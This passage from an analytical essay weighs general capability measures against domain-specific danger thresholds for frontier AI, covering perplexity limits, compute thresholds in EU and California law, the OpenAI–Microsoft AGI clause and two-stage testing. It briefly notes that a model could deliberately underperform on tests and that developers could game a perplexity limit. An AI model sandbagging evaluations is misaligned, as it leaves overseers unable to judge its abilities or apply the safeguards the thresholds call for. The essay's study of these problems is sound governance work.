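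Unreleased models complicate this. METR included Anthropic's internal models when it used Epoch's index to estimate that the company's progress had nearly doubled in speed. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that someone looking only at public models can still argue that progress was steady except for one jump at Claude Mythos. General and cyber abilities may therefore have sped up together, while the public index missed part of the general gain.

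OpenAI's perplexity figures also suggest a general acceleration. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published scores. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. But OpenAI measured the scores on a small set of text from its own codebase, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is a measurement artifact.

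Even if the link is strong, the choice of index can decide whether a trigger fires. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity, although they were released almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning models. A trigger based on perplexity would hardly have responded to that progress.

### Danger items in a general benchmark

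Morris and colleagues offer a way to join the two scales without relying on a correlation between them. An AGI benchmark could include tasks that test the abilities behind Anthropic's ASLs, so that one round of testing would provide both an AGI rating and evidence of whether the ASL triggers have been met.

A single overall score would obscure changes in performance on the dangerous items. If 20 of 1,000 items concern weapons, a model that goes from failing all 20 to passing all 20 gains only two percentage points from them. To catch that change, the developer would have to report those items separately and set a threshold for them, which would amount to a safety threshold for one domain inside a larger benchmark.

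The two kinds of item also need different treatment. Testers can improve a general benchmark by discussing its tasks in public, but publishing detailed weapons questions with marked answers could help an attacker. Testers should use every available method to bring out the model's ability on the dangerous items, while a ladder may call for ordinary working conditions. Anthropic no longer uses ASLs to describe what models can do, so the benchmark would need to match other thresholds. The suggestion works best for ordinary skills that matter to both scales, such as programming, where developers can avoid running similar tests twice.

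### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers have chosen training compute, a general measure that requires no testing of the model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission but may argue that the model is an exception, and the Commission can add models below the threshold. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

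Developers can estimate compute before training begins, and a model can't lower the figure by deliberately underperforming on a test. But developers keep getting more ability out of the same amount of compute. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that better algorithms increase this efficiency by a factor of 2.8 a year. At that rate, a developer in 2026 could match a model that took 10^25 operations in 2023 with about 4.6 × 10^23 (10^25 / 2.8³). The EU's presumption would cover the old model and miss the new one, although they are equally capable. A fixed compute threshold can identify the largest training runs of its time, but it is a poor way to identify models that reach a fixed level of danger.

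The weakness matters less because a developer that passes the compute threshold has to assess the model's risks and follow its own framework, and the thresholds in that framework determine the safeguards. Neither law orders the developer to stop or to install weapons filters at that point.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

OpenAI would go further and use a general measure of capability to limit AI systems. In addition to a series of thresholds that developers could pass only with adequate safeguards, it proposes limits on how far AI may surpass people in intelligence. Its reason is that people might be unable to control a system they cannot understand, even one whose goals match their own. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable.

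The limit relative to people turns the central comparison in a capability ladder into a rule. The series of thresholds resembles today's safety policies, except that the thresholds would be general and shared by all developers. OpenAI gives no number for either. Sam Altman called the limits a "high-level idea" in a statement reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*. He wrote that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming. OpenAI also wants international approaches to determine "when and how development should slow or stop".

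Perplexity suits the series of thresholds better than it suits the limit relative to people, because it does not compare models with people. Nobody can tell from a score of 0.70 whether a model matches the median professional or is far ahead of the best one. OpenAI would need its "other evaluations" to determine that, and it has not named them.

Pachocki lists four weaknesses of the measure himself, as Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reports:

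- Developers use different test data, which makes scores hard to compare.
- Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about.
- It misses progress after the first stage of training. Reasoning step by step makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity.
- Text has some inherent unpredictability, so there is a floor below which no model can go, and nobody knows where it is.

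It is hard to space the limits without knowing the floor. If the floor were 0.60, a fall from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half of the remaining avoidable error, the same share as a fall from 1.00 to 0.80. Two limits 0.05 apart could then mark a small difference in ability at the top of the range and a large one near the floor. The time between limits is also uncertain. A developer would go from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months at the pace since February 2026, but in about 2.7 years at the earlier pace.

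The problem of comparing models from different companies is easier to fix. Models divide text into pieces called tokens, and the method varies between companies. If two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total error of 120 units, the one that divides it into 120 tokens has an error of 1.00 per token, and the one that uses 150 tokens has an error of 0.80. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple limit on error per token would restrict Anthropic first. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggested dividing the error by the length of the text in bytes, which would give both models in the example the same score. Microsoft could already publish a comparable figure, 0.819 for MAI-2 Base, because it uses OpenAI's method of dividing text and had access to OpenAI's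 test data.

The hardest weakness to repair in a limit on pre-training perplexity is that it misses progress from later training. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build more capable AIs without breaking the limit. They still support a simple version of the proposal, a promise not to train models with lower perplexity for at least a few months, if a reasonable third party judges compliance.

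Support for a perplexity limit depends on what the limit is meant to do. Larsen and colleagues think developers should slow down now, so they don't mind that perplexity doesn't correspond to a particular danger. Someone choosing between biology filters and tighter network security needs to know which danger a model poses, and perplexity can't show that.

### The AGI clause

For several years, OpenAI and Microsoft attached consequences to the label AGI itself. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, and its licence covered only technology from before AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had been reached. The profit definition and the expert panel came later. Under the terms of October 2025, if the panel had decided that OpenAI had reached AGI, Microsoft would have lost its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to OpenAI's research methods. Microsoft would have kept its rights to models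 and products until 2032 either way.

In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft announced terms that no longer depend on AGI. OpenAI will pay Microsoft until 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of its technological progress, and Microsoft will have a non-exclusive licence until 2032. A declaration of AGI therefore appears to no longer affect what either company pays or owns. When Greg Brockman welcomed the "AGI era" that September, he was making a claim about technology and marketing that had no effect on payments.

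Each change made the verdict harder to manipulate. Independent experts replaced a board with a stake in the outcome, and then a fixed date replaced the experts, so the contract no longer depended on measuring AGI. Two firms can use a date to divide revenue, but a developer can't use one as a safety threshold, because nobody knows when a model will become dangerous.

### Pressure on the measurement

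The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. A company that has to stop at a perplexity of 0.70 benefits if its model scores worse but remains as useful. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme case of a developer who builds a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to a letter that occurs in the test text.

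An auditor would notice that trick, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler ones. A company might train on data that worsens the score in a way that is hard to undo, or train its model to predict several tokens at once. It could have good technical reasons for either, so an auditor might not be able to tell whether it was cheating. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that developers could easily raise perplexity while barely harming the abilities they care about. Davidmanheim replied that perplexity would be harder to distort than most other plausible measures, unless developers deliberately sabotaged the score on a given dataset.

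The score can also mislead when nobody is cheating. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the model with lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one, because perplexity also rewards confidence. An invented example with 100 two-way choices shows how:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Choices it gets right | 90 | 80 |
| Probability it gives the correct option when right | 60% | 99% |
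| Probability it gives the correct option when wrong | 40% | 40% |
| Log-perplexity | 0.55 | 0.19 |

Model B makes twice as many mistakes and has by far the better score.

A limit would also give companies a reason to keep improving their algorithms, which it doesn't measure, without using them in a large training run. If the limit ended, or one company broke it, the stored improvements could cause a sudden jump in capability, and anyone who stole them could use them at once. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also restrict the buildup of unused algorithms.

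Domain thresholds face pressure too. Larsen and colleagues consider perplexity harder to manipulate than a promise to write an adequate safety case, because it is a concrete number. The objection is therefore a reason to attach a modest consequence to a general measure, not to rule one out. A company will take fewer risks to avoid three weeks of testing than to avoid a halt in training.

### General measures first, domain tests second

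In a two-stage design, a developer uses a general measure to decide when to run full tests in every risk domain, and uses the domain results to decide on safeguards. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an early version, in which an international authority would inspect and audit any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute, while projects below the threshold would need no licences or audits. Anthropic's former rule of testing again after fourfold growth in effective compute had the same structure within one company.

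How well this works depends on how closely general and dangerous abilities are linked. The earlier invented example of 2,000 models, 100 of them dangerous, can show this, with the same test for the domain and a miss still 50 times as costly as a false alarm. Suppose also that both abilities follow a normal distribution, that the dangerous models are the top 5% in the dangerous ability, and that the general marker flags the top 30% in general ability. Losses are in units of F, the cost of one false alarm:

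| Correlation between the two abilities | Dangerous models above the marker | Loss if the marker alone triggers safeguards | Loss if the domain test alone does | Loss if the marker prompts the domain test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99.6% | 520 F | 630 F | 370 F |
| 0.8 | 96% | 720 F | 630 F | 550 F |
| 0.7 | 89% | 1,070 F | 630 F | 880 F |
| 0.5 | 72% | 1,950 F | 630 F | 1,710 F |

At a correlation of 0.9, a single scale does better than the domain test alone, so its supporters would have a good case if the correlation were that high. The two-stage design does better still, because the domain test removes four-fifths of the false alarms. Once the correlation falls a little below 0.8, the two-stage design no longer does better than testing every model, because the marker misses too many dangerous models, which then go untested.

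The developer can make up for a weaker correlation by testing more models. If the marker sends half of all models to the domain test, the loss at a correlation of 0.7 falls from 880 F to about 560 F. Testing the extra models only takes time, and most of their users never notice. A first stage can therefore be quite inaccurate as long as it triggers early. The example leaves out the cost of the tests and assumes that the domain test is equally accurate on all models. The results would be worse if testers tended to underestimate the dangerous abilities of models with modest general scores.

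A general marker is least useful for specialised models. A system trained on genetic sequences might be excellent at designing proteins but unable to hold a conversation. A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, allowed for this. Its general reporting threshold was 10^26 operations, but the threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data was 10^23. A developer could similarly send any model specially trained in a risk domain straight to the tests for that domain.

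The second stage also has to include a search for dangers that are not on the list. Pachocki admits that OpenAI may not be testing for the next abilities to appear. If a model passes the marker and no domain test finds a danger, the developer has learned only that the model lacks the dangers it tested for. Before relying on that result, the developer could give outside experts a few weeks to explore what the model does unusually well. A general measure can trigger this search, which no domain threshold can do.

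### Automated AI research

Automated AI research falls partly into both stages. An AI that does research better than any person would be a milestone on a ladder, and it could also shorten the time left to prepare for every other danger. Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on how fast AI capabilities improve, and METR measured that speed with Epoch's general index. Here the general measure prompts tests and also supplies much of the evidence on whether the threshold has been crossed.

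The same estimate can then lead to two different conclusions. METR estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, which implies very roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. Someone describing progress would report that the rate had probably not quite doubled. A developer that acts whenever it can't rule out a danger would treat the threshold as reached. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, concluding from her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy that the threshold "has already been crossed". Part of the disagreement comes from the threshold's other conditions, which can't be judged from speed alone.

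One of those conditions is the cause of the acceleration. METR thinks AI research done by AI probably explains most of the speed-up at Anthropic. OpenAI attributes its own steep fall in perplexity mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation, according to Free Press Journal. Two companies could show the same curve, one because its models have begun to improve their successors and the other because it built more data centres years ago. Only the first would have reason to expect the acceleration to reinforce itself. To tell them apart, testers have to study how researchers use AI and what limits their work. METR did this at Anthropic and observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis from the public version, so outsiders cannot check it.

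A finding in this domain should also change the triggers in all the others. Developers calculate how early a trigger must fire from how fast their models improve, so if that speed doubles, the existing triggers fire too late. Pachocki warns that an avalanche of advances in the first stage of training could come as soon as 2027, and doubts that AI's help with alignment and monitoring will keep pace. A developer that reaches the research threshold would have to recalculate its triggers for biology and cybersecurity and test more often, even if its current models show no new ability in either.

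Surpassing human AI researchers has less effect on the capability ladder than on safety thresholds. A system could surpass every human AI researcher and still be Emerging in social skills or spatial reasoning, and its overall rating would not change until it or a successor improved at most other tasks. If a government waited for an Expert rating before taking notice, the systems doing the research could reach and pass that rating within a few months.
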